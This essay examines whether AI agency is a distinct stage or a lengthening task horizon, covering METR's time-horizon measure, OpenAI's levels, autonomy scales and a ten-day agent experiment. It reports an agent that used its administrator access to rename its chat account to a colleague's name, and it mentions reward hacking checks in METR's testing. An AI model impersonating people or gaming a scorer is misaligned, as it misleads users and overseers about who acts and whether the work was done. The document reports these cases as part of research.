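# Agency in AI systems: a distinct stage or a lengthening task horizon

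## What the "Agents" level and the time horizon each measure

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with tools, observes the results and continues towards a goal over many steps. A chatbot asked about a broken program will suggest a repair, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Agents usually consist of a language model, which picks the next action, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

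There are two common ways to describe how far such systems have come. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sorts progress in AI into five ordered levels. "Agents" is the third, and a system has either reached it or it hasn't. METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, in minutes or hours. The level and the time estimate are different kinds of description, even if both are supposed to track the same ability.

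### The five levels

OpenAI presented its ladder to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024, and two days later Bloomberg, in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, reported it to everyone else. The levels are steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning computers that do most tasks better than people:

1. Chatbots: AI that converses in ordinary language.
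2. Reasoners: AI that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents: AI that takes actions.
4. Innovators: AI that helps to invent things.
5. Organizations: AI that does the work of a whole organisation.

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the list, which they considered a work in progress, and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. They put the company at level 1, close to reaching level 2. Bloomberg's report mentions no test that a system must pass to reach a level. Level 2 at least offers a comparison with a person who has a doctorate, while level 3 has only a description, which exists in two versions.

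Bloomberg's article describes agents as systems that can "spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf". Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with one line for each level. In that list, as given in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, the line for agents is just "systems that can take actions". Sharon Goldman (2024) also gives the shorter definition in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, and complains that the list never mentions AGI, supposedly the destination.

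Unlike the document's wording, Bloomberg's includes a length of time. A program that checks the weather, books a restaurant table and stops within forty seconds fits the document's description because it takes actions. But its run is several thousand times shorter than Bloomberg's wording requires.

Neither wording specifies a success rate or a kind of task. Read literally, Bloomberg's line would include a system that spends three days on a job and fails. Axios also noticed that OpenAI's levels never mention autonomy, in the sense of AI acting on its own initiative without human direction, although it is hard to see how a system could spend several days acting for someone who had to approve every step. It is also unclear whose days these are. "Spend several days" sounds like the system's own running time, which is not what METR's hours measure.

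### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it is funded mainly by private philanthropy and gets free computing credits from the big AI companies whose models it tests. It introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

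The length of a task is the time skilled people take to do it, called human time here. METR tests an AI system on many tasks, with human times from a few seconds to many hours. The system tends to succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. Its 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds about half the time, which METR finds by fitting a curve of success against human time. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR predicts an even chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

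Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reads METR's chart as showing a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The second figure is uncertain because METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

A time horizon needs a stated success rate. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The two figures differ by more than a factor of ten for the same model on the same tasks.

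A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length can be much more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

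The time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. They know their field but are new to the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Such a person could finish a two-hour task in two hours, while someone who already knew the code might need much less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts that extrapolate the horizon, cites an estimate that a specialist in the exact field could be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. If that is right, the same model could have a ten-hour or a one-hour horizon, depending on who was timed.

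The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the linear assumption was about right outside that range. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

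The time horizon is still useful, but it measures performance on a particular collection of tasks, mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used through the spring of 2026. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

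### Human time, run time and steps

METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI system spends on it, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 12 hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. They often write code in one go where a person would write it piece by piece, and they have less to look up.

Run time, the clock time a system spends working, depends on things that have little to do with the task. It is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, which varies widely between models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents working at a computer's command line for up to three hours. In that test, MiniMax M3 took 23 seconds per step and Hunyuan hy4 took 141, so a hundred steps would last about 38 minutes with the first and nearly four hours with the second. Across the models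 tested, agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond.

A long run is not much of an achievement in itself and can be a bad sign. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse microscope images and similar biological data, the runs with the worst scores lasted a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the good ones. Within any single task, though, run time and score were unrelated, which suggests that the hard tasks took longer and were failed more often.

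Step counts don't depend on how fast the model's servers are, and they follow human time to some extent. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where agents operate ordinary desktop software, no task that was hard for people took agents fewer than 150 steps on average, while about a fifth of the easy ones did. Success followed human time less closely. But step counts are hard to compare across agents. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems, and the agent that ran longest, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, had a median run of 19.5 hours but also the fewest recorded steps, a median of 261. This is partly because scaffolds count steps differently, and one may log a single step where another logs ten.

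*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run, taken from another team's released records, that shows how much these lengths can differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed it to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

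The run took 98 actions but changed little in the outside world. The two changes that mattered were a new account name and a message sent to the wrong person. A human could do the whole job quickly, provided the colleague answers. Most of the run's length came from the failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's required horizon from a run's realised horizon, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

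Benchmarks described as "long" are also long in different ways. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, and Wang and colleagues point out that its runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) while the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, instead sets a clock-time budget of up to eight hours. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, though both involve long tasks in some sense.

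Bloomberg's "several days" adds another length, how long someone wants the agent to keep working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested separately whether agents can work for a requested time. They asked agents to work for periods from about a minute to several days on tasks such as coding and automated research, and counted a run as on time if it came within 5% of the request. OpenAI's Astra kept to the requested times, but Anthropic's Fable did not. They conclude that an agent that can complete a task can't necessarily work for the whole of a requested period. So a system could, in principle, meet the "several days" wording with a short time horizon, or always stop early despite a long one.

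### What counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Otherwise, anyone could create a long horizon by stringing short tasks together. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even if one model does them in a row. METR treats a search for particular facts in a ten-million-word text the same way, since many people or copies of a model could each take a portion. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

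An agent can fit Bloomberg's wording of level 3 while doing only short tasks under METR's rule. If an agent answers a company's customer emails day and night for three days, at five minutes per email, it has spent several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Under METR's rule, it has done a five-minute task 864 times.

Vending-Bench is less clear-cut. The decisions are simple, but what to order today depends on what is already on its way, and Wang and colleagues mention runs that went wrong because the agent forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. A different worker could take over each simulated day only if they were also told the state of the business. That seems enough to make it one task, though its 20 million tokens don't measure how long a person would need. Wang and colleagues use a similar criterion, with no numerical threshold. They count a task as long-horizon if success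 depends critically on the agent remembering the current state, keeping track of dependencies, or recovering from mistakes as the work goes on.

Under the document's wording of level 3, "agent" is a kind of system. A model with tools and a loop is an agent, whether its time horizon is two minutes or twelve hours, and a model without them isn't. Bloomberg's wording makes "agent" a point on a scale, but doesn't give the unit or the success rate. OpenAI's recent reporting is closer to the second reading. *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimated that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Like METR, it measured task length by human working time, but it held the length fixed and tracked the change in success rate. Looking for the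 moment when models began to act makes sense if "agent" names a kind of system, but if it names a point on a scale, the date of level 3 depends on the threshold someone chooses.

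## The cases for a distinct agent stage and for a separate autonomy scale

Two ways of describing agents don't depend on task length. One treats acting as different in kind from answering, so a system becomes an agent when it crosses some line. The other puts autonomy on a separate scale, based on how much a system does without a person. On this view, the deployer usually decides the level, whatever the system is capable of.

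### Answering and acting

A chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone believes the answer and acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake may have changed something before anyone notices. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out rules for AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. They draw one of their lines at the point where a system carries out steps itself, when "failures become actions rather than advice". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare two AI financial advisers, one that can only recommend trades and one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

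A script that deletes old files every night changes the world, but few people would call it an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agents and their scaffolds by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an agent by a closed loop of five operations: perceiving its environment, keeping track of the task, deciding what to do, acting, and adapting to the feedback. The script doesn't qualify because it would do the same thing whatever it found on the disk, and a single call to a language model doesn't qualify because it gets no feedback. Other traits that people associate with agents follow from the loop. A system that sees the results of its actions can notice an error and try something else. If it also keeps its goal from one step to the next, nobody has to prompt each step.

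A language model can't form this loop alone because it only produces text. The scaffold has to run the model's commands and return the results. The same model can therefore be part of an agent or not, depending on the software around it. Guo and colleagues mention SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers changed how a model viewed and edited files. Its score on software repairs rose substantially with the model unchanged. So if agency is a stage, whole systems reach it, and engineers can sometimes get a system there without a better model.

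Not everyone draws the line for agency between answering and acting. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, count a question-answering system as a minimal agent if someone has delegated the answering to it and checks the answers against the task. Such a system has a model, a scaffold and a workspace like any other agent, but its scaffold only combines the question with source material, and it reads its workspace without changing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate the plain chat version of ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of power over the world, because it influences what people think and decide.

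These definitions are reasonable for people who study delegated work or AI governance, but anyone installing the system would still want to know whether it can overwrite files or only read them. The bigger problem with treating the loop as a stage is that it is so easy to reach. Even the forty-second weather program from the previous section would qualify if it tried a second website when the first was down. If level 3 requires only that, it is a small step after "Reasoners".

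### Four crossings in a ten-day task

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) make a more demanding version of the argument in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, a paper from the software company Salesforce. They say that long tasks are different because of what a run outlasts, whatever its size, and they name four such things: the context window, the life of a process, the interval at which a person checks, and the interval between failures. Each time a run outlasts one of these, the agent loses something it had been relying on, and the system needs a new mechanism to replace it.

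They tested their design on a ten-day job in which an agent had to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts come from an older copy of the model. The published result was that training collapses when the copy is too far out of date, and that a statistical correction prevents this. The agent had to show both effects, on a small model and a large one, while a person checked in once a day.

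The context window is the amount of text a model can take in during one call, and ten days of code, logs and test results don't fit. Many scaffolds compress the older text when the window fills up, which can silently erase instructions the agent still needs. Nijkamp and colleagues instead divided the work into seven levels by time scale, from a tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week. Each level had a file of limited size that summarised the level below. The session that made the decisions, which they call the driver, could read no more than forty lines of any log and handed the rest to other sessions to summarise.

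A process is one running program or session, and it ends sooner or later, for instance when a machine restarts. Even a good summary is lost if it existed only in that session's memory. In this campaign, nothing was allowed to exist only in a model's context, and every number in the files needed a stated source. A new session read the last checkpoint first, then the person's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the experiments in progress. The driver went through 47 context resets and resumed from the files each time.

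A person who checks in once a day isn't there to type "continue", so a clock started the driver. At each start, the driver read its files, applied rules it had written beforehand, acted, saved the new state and set its next start time. It ran 211 times in eight days, or about 26 times a day. The agent referred about two dozen matters to the person, and each answer became a standing decision that the driver read at every start, so it didn't have to ask again.

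**The interval between failures.** Over ten days, something will break. If the driver died, a separate program restarted it from its last checkpoint, but stopped after repeated restarts. Another failure occurred when a session watching a job finished before the job did, which could leave a machine idle until the driver next woke. Nijkamp and colleagues report that they first added a rule to every worker's instructions, but the failure happened again. They then changed the scaffold so that a session could not end while its job was running, and the failure did not recur. This is a single case, but it illustrates the argument, because a new mechanism worked after an instruction to the model had failed.

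The agent reproduced the published result at both model sizes, using about 40 experiments and 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU hours allowed. The authors call the campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark. They didn't run a second agent on the same job without the files, the clock or the restarts, so the campaign can't show that each of these was necessary. The case that they were necessary rests more on logic, since a session that has ended can't remember anything and a person who is asleep can't restart it.

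Even so, only part of their argument is about thresholds. Four of the seven requirements they derive come from crossing them. A fifth, delegation, comes from having more work than one process can do. The last two, correctness and cost, become more pressing with longer runs and more autonomy, as unchecked errors and the bill for the most capable model add up. These pressures increase gradually and look much more like the difficulty a time horizon is supposed to capture.

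### Several boundaries and no single stage

Guo and colleagues sort tasks into four levels according to the demands they make on the scaffold:

| Level | Kind of task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Single-step | Searching, translating, calculating |
| L2 | Multi-step | Filling in forms, generating code |
| L3 | Long-horizon | Changing a whole code repository, research |
| L4 | Open-ended | Monitoring, independent exploration |

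The survey describes the step from L2 to L3 as "usually" the most consequential. Up to L2, an agent can mostly get by with local reasoning and simple checks. At L3, its plans, partial results and failed attempts have to persist beyond a single prompt window. At L4, it also needs a budget and rules for when to stop and when to call a person. The survey presents this as a judgement about where systems come under strain and does not support it with measurements of a drop in success between the levels.

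The L2–L3 step is close to Nijkamp and colleagues' first crossing. Guo and colleagues use the word "agent" below that step, since a system that fills in a form and corrects a rejected entry already has the closed loop. Their survey therefore has one boundary that defines agents and a higher one that they consider more important.

The crossings can also happen separately in practice. If nobody checks its replies, the agent from the previous section that answers customer emails for three days, at five minutes per email, outlasts the person's attention and probably a process or two. But it never comes near the end of its context window, because it starts each email with a fresh context. An agent that spends forty minutes reading a huge archive while its user watches does come near the end of its context window, but it doesn't outlast the user's attention or its process.

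| Boundary | Ten-day experiment | Three days of emails | Forty minutes in an archive, with the user watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop of action and feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outgrows the context window | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outlives a process | Yes | Probably | No |
| Outlasts a person's attention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outlasts the time between failures | Yes | Probably | No |
| Work stays open after delivery | No | Yes | No |

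The last row comes from Xu and colleagues, who distinguish work that is finished when the agent delivers its result from work that later events can reopen. Reproducing an experiment is finished once the result is delivered, however long it took, while managing a company's inbox continues because new messages keep arriving.

It is unclear which of these, if any, is the agent stage. The closed loop sorts systems fairly cleanly but sets a very low bar. The survey supports the context window, but that boundary moves every time a developer releases a model with a longer window. Crossing it also need not look like a break. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the length of a task and the length of a model's context as logically independent, because a scaffold can summarise aggressively and fit a long task into a short window. It also separates three places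 where a task's continuity can be kept, namely inside one context, in a scaffold that goes beyond it, or in a memory that persists across tasks and sessions. That makes two boundaries, whereas Guo and colleagues emphasise one.

The limit of the person's attention has the best claim to mark a distinct stage. While someone is watching, they can remind the agent of what it has forgotten, restart it after a crash and work around a broken tool, so the other three crossings need automatic mechanisms only when nobody is watching. Nijkamp and colleagues similarly say that below a certain level of autonomy the person supplies what is missing, and above it the architecture must. This boundary also fits Bloomberg's phrase about "several days" of actions, because a user can't watch for that long without sleeping.

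But where this boundary falls depends on the person. If one researcher checks every hour and another checks every day, the same agent on the same five-hour job crosses the boundary for the first and not for the second. A stage that depends on how often the user checks fits better on a scale of how much people leave the system to do than on a ladder of AI progress.

### Autonomy on a scale of its own

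Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea machines. The best known today comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose levels for cars run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself in all conditions.

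Google DeepMind brought levels of autonomy into the debate on artificial general intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that later writers call "Levels of AGI", grade systems by performance, generality and autonomy. On the performance scale, an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" outperforms everyone. The autonomy levels describe the AI's role for its user, which can be a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or, at the highest level, an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets autonomy in this framework as a separate dimension of how people and systems interact, one that doesn't determine how capable a system is. According to The Decoder, each new autonomy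 level brings its own kinds of interaction and risks.

An agent is the third of five steps in OpenAI's list, below inventors and whole organisations, but the fifth and last level of autonomy in DeepMind's, where it means a system that works entirely by itself. Because the two companies use the word differently, a claim that "agents have arrived" could be true on one scale and false on the other.

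Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice that doesn't have to follow from capability. They write that earlier frameworks suggested powerful capabilities make agents effective only at higher levels of autonomy, but argue that they can do so at any level. They name their five levels after the user's role, so their "consultant" is the person, whereas Morris and colleagues use the term for the AI.

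To show that the level can be chosen freely, they keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same and give it the same request at every level. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide up the work. The user might keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
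3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user about preferences and sources. The user can pause it or request changes, but may have no way of taking control.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example to get a password or confirm the format of the report.
5. **Observer.** The agent delivers the whole report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

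Feng and colleagues put Operator, an OpenAI product in which an AI uses a computer, at level 2. (Their level 1 is also called "operator.") OpenAI's own ladder classes any system that takes actions as an agent, whether its user shares the work or only watches, so it can't make this distinction.

### A short leash and a long one

Suppose a company has a coding agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours but makes it ask permission before every command. On a job of 200 commands, an employee has to click "approve" 200 times, and work stops when that employee goes home. The company also has a small program that can use only a calculator. It adds up the latest invoices once a minute, day and night. In a 30-day month it does 43,200 sums without supervision or approval.

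Both cases follow examples in Feng and colleagues. The coding agent has a much longer time horizon than the calculator but much less autonomy. If the company removed the approval step, the coding agent would rise several levels of autonomy with no change in its time horizon.

Zheng and colleagues built a procedure around this separation that gives each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The capability level caps the autonomy level, and reviewers lower the autonomy level from that cap until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the system acts only when a person calls on it, the company has to redesign the application. Reviewers used the procedure on a data engineering agent that ExxonMobil had already deployed, and set its autonomy below its capability level because of the risk, how easily people could undo its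 actions, and whether the organisation was ready.

The ceiling creates a problem for the calculator. Zheng and colleagues allow a C1 system, one that merely provides results when called, no more than A1. Read strictly, this means nobody could leave the invoice program to run unattended. Yet they also write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which the invoice program has. The second statement seems right for narrow, repetitive work, where the program needs no judgement. The ceiling makes more sense for open-ended work, since a system that loses track of its task after an hour could make little use of permission to run a week-long project. So capability limits useful autonomy on long, varied jobs but hardly matters on short, repetitive ones.

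Low autonomy doesn't guarantee safety either. Feng and colleagues imagine two agents that can earn money online, one unaided and the other with a single approval from its user. A test that only measures whether an agent succeeds alone would mark the first as dangerous and the second as safe. But if users approve without thinking, the two pose about the same risk.

### Four dimensions instead of one

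For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy is one of four things that vary among agents. Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy level, 3, as one with considerably greater powers that has to work through people. Goal complexity covers the number of subgoals, the choices between them and the constraints on them. Generality is the range of tasks that a system can handle. Each of the four has levels from 0 to 5, and the authors use them to draw up profiles of actual systems:

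| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, has the same autonomy level as a general-purpose assistant with tools, but much lower levels on the other dimensions. Waymo has the highest autonomy in the table and less generality than either chatbot. Going from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, roughly from a chatbot to an agent, adds one level on three of the dimensions and none on the fourth. That counts mildly against a distinct agent stage, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a stronger model as well as one with tools. The levels are also the authors' judgements, and a step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size on each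 scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing METR's 2025 paper, suggest the length of the tasks a system completes, relative to the time people need, as one proxy for goal complexity. If they are right, the time horizon tracks part of one of the four dimensions in their scheme. Length may miss other parts of goal complexity. For example, a search drone that has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards has a harder goal than one that only has to cover ground, even if both flights last an hour.

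Autonomy is at least as hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the testers let the user help a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. But this tends to measure ability again. The coding agent from the example above would stop at its first command and get a low level with its approval step in place, but without that step it might finish everything and get a 5. The testers must first decide whether the approval step is part of the agent, and the company that installed it would say that it is. Some evaluators avoid this difficulty by defining autonomy as the hardest task that a system completes reliably, but this definition no longer separates autonomy from ability.

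### What each position predicts

Both positions predict differences between cases that the time horizon treats as the same.

A mathematical proof whose working fits on a few pages and a hunt for a fault through hundreds of files might each take a person three hours. METR's fitted curve gives a model the same chance of success on both. If the crossing argument is right, an agent in a simple scaffold will do worse on the fault hunt, because its notes overflow the context window. A better system of files would then close much of the gap with no change to the model, and a longer context window would delay the problem until jobs got longer. On this view, what people can delegate should improve abruptly when engineers add a missing mechanism, such as the clock in the ten-day experiment, and then improve slowly until agents reach the next limit. Testing whether failures become abruptly more common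 at particular lengths would require experiments on tasks of many lengths, and the ten-day campaign was a single run of a single task.

If the crossing argument is right, the kind of failure should also change. Before a crossing, an agent should fail mainly because it reasons badly or lacks a skill. After it, a capable model should fail by repeating work, waiting for an answer that nobody will send, or losing an instruction. A task horizon doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure.

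If autonomy is a separate scale, the same model should operate at very different levels of autonomy at the same time, in different companies or even in different departments of one company. The level would often depend on whether people can undo the model's actions. Zheng and colleagues compare a coding agent that commits changes to a repository, where someone can restore the old version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, whose effects nobody can reverse. Even though the coding job might take a day and the chemical command a second, it would be sensible to let the coding agent work without approval and require the other agent to ask for it.

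A separate scale also allows autonomy to fall while ability rises, since a more capable system can do more damage and its owners may watch it more closely. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, the levels at which a person calls on the system, takes its advice or supervises its actions. A model's time horizon could double several times while its applications stay at those levels.

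## The case for agency as a lengthening task horizon

People who measure AI by time horizon treat "agent" much like "tall", as a matter of degree with a threshold that each speaker chooses. A system that spends a minute finding a fact online and a system that spends a day tracking down a fault in a large program both take a step, look at the result and carry on. The second system just gets further before it goes wrong. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how far a system gets than whether it is an agent.

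### Ngo's proposal

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested grading AI by task length in a 2023 post called "Clarifying and predicting AGI", a year before OpenAI showed its employees the five levels. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 version of the paper that introduced METR's measure, summarises his proposal as measuring general AI ability by the time horizon at which AI systems outperform most human experts at most tasks.

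A one-hour system in Ngo's sense would have to beat most lawyers at reviewing a short contract, most teachers at planning a lesson, and most other experts at nearly anything they do in an hour. METR's version only has to finish software tasks of that length about half the time, without having to beat human experts. An hour on METR's scale is therefore much weaker evidence of general ability than an hour on Ngo's, but METR can measure it.

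Kwa and colleagues wanted the measure because ordinary benchmarks are useful only for a short time. A new test is too hard for every model, then a year or two later the best models get nearly everything right, and scores on the old and new tests have no common unit. That makes it hard to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. Measuring the length of tasks in minutes of human work puts both models on one scale.

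### From tasks to a horizon

For its 2025 paper, METR first collected 170 tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The HCAST suite supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging from about a minute to around 30 hours long. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single decisions that a programmer makes in 30 seconds or less.

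| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

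Kwa and colleagues at METR write that the tasks at the bottom of their scale, which take under a minute, test knowledge and "do not require agency". At about a minute, tasks begin to resemble pieces of useful work, and at about ten minutes, the easiest meaningful step of a real software project. At around an hour, some are worth paying for on their own.

Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones, which is where someone who believes in a distinct agent stage would look for a break. But three things change at that point: the short questions end and HCAST begins, the tasks start to need agency, and METR switches from a simple prompt to a scaffold in which the model can run commands. Any of these could cause the jump. Acting may be harder than answering, or METR's own short questions may just have been easy for their length.

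The next step is to time people, for which METR used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST tasks, people worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating. RE-Bench problems have no natural end, so METR rated all of them at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours.

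METR then combines the times from successful attempts at each task with a geometric mean, which multiplies the times together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of times. If three people need one, two and eight hours, their geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is more than three and a half. The geometric mean is less affected by one slow person, and it suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts the same as going from four to eight.

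Each model then attempts every task several times, about eight in 2025 and six now. Runs count as passes or failures, so an agent that completes most of an eight-hour task usually gets no credit. People check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so nine crossword tasks would count as three.

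This leaves a long list of passes and failures, each paired with the time a human takes to do the task. METR fits one curve to each model's results.

A model's time horizon lies somewhere in the middle of what it can do, so the model fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. For example, o1 completed some tasks that took people more than four hours, while its horizon, according to Lee, was about 40 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, incorrectly says that a model's score comes from the longest task it can complete.

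### The curve, worked for GPT-5

The curve has a short formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the chance is one half whatever b is. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of log h − log t.

Two points on the curve are enough to find h and b. When METR first measured GPT-5, in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Putting the 80% point into the formula:

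0.8 = 1 / (1 + (25/137)^b)

(25/137)^b = 0.25

b = ln 0.25 / ln (25/137) ≈ 0.81

Turning the formula round gives the human time for any success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

| Success rate | Human time of the task, on GPT-5's fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 30 seconds |
| 95% | About 4 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | About 12½ hours |

This table is probably the best argument for treating agency as a matter of degree. GPT-5 is reliable on tasks of a few minutes, succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks, and is unlikely to complete a task that takes a day and a half of office work. Choosing one of these rows as the point where a system becomes an agent would be a decision about how much failure to accept.

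Nobody measured the values in the top rows. The fit has only two adjustable parameters, so everything above 80% comes from the shape of the formula. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explains that even the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at anything. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

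The value of b is also uncertain. The same arithmetic gives about 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, and about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5's 50% horizon stayed at 137 minutes, its 95% horizon would be about seven minutes with a b of 1.0 and about one minute with a b of 0.6.

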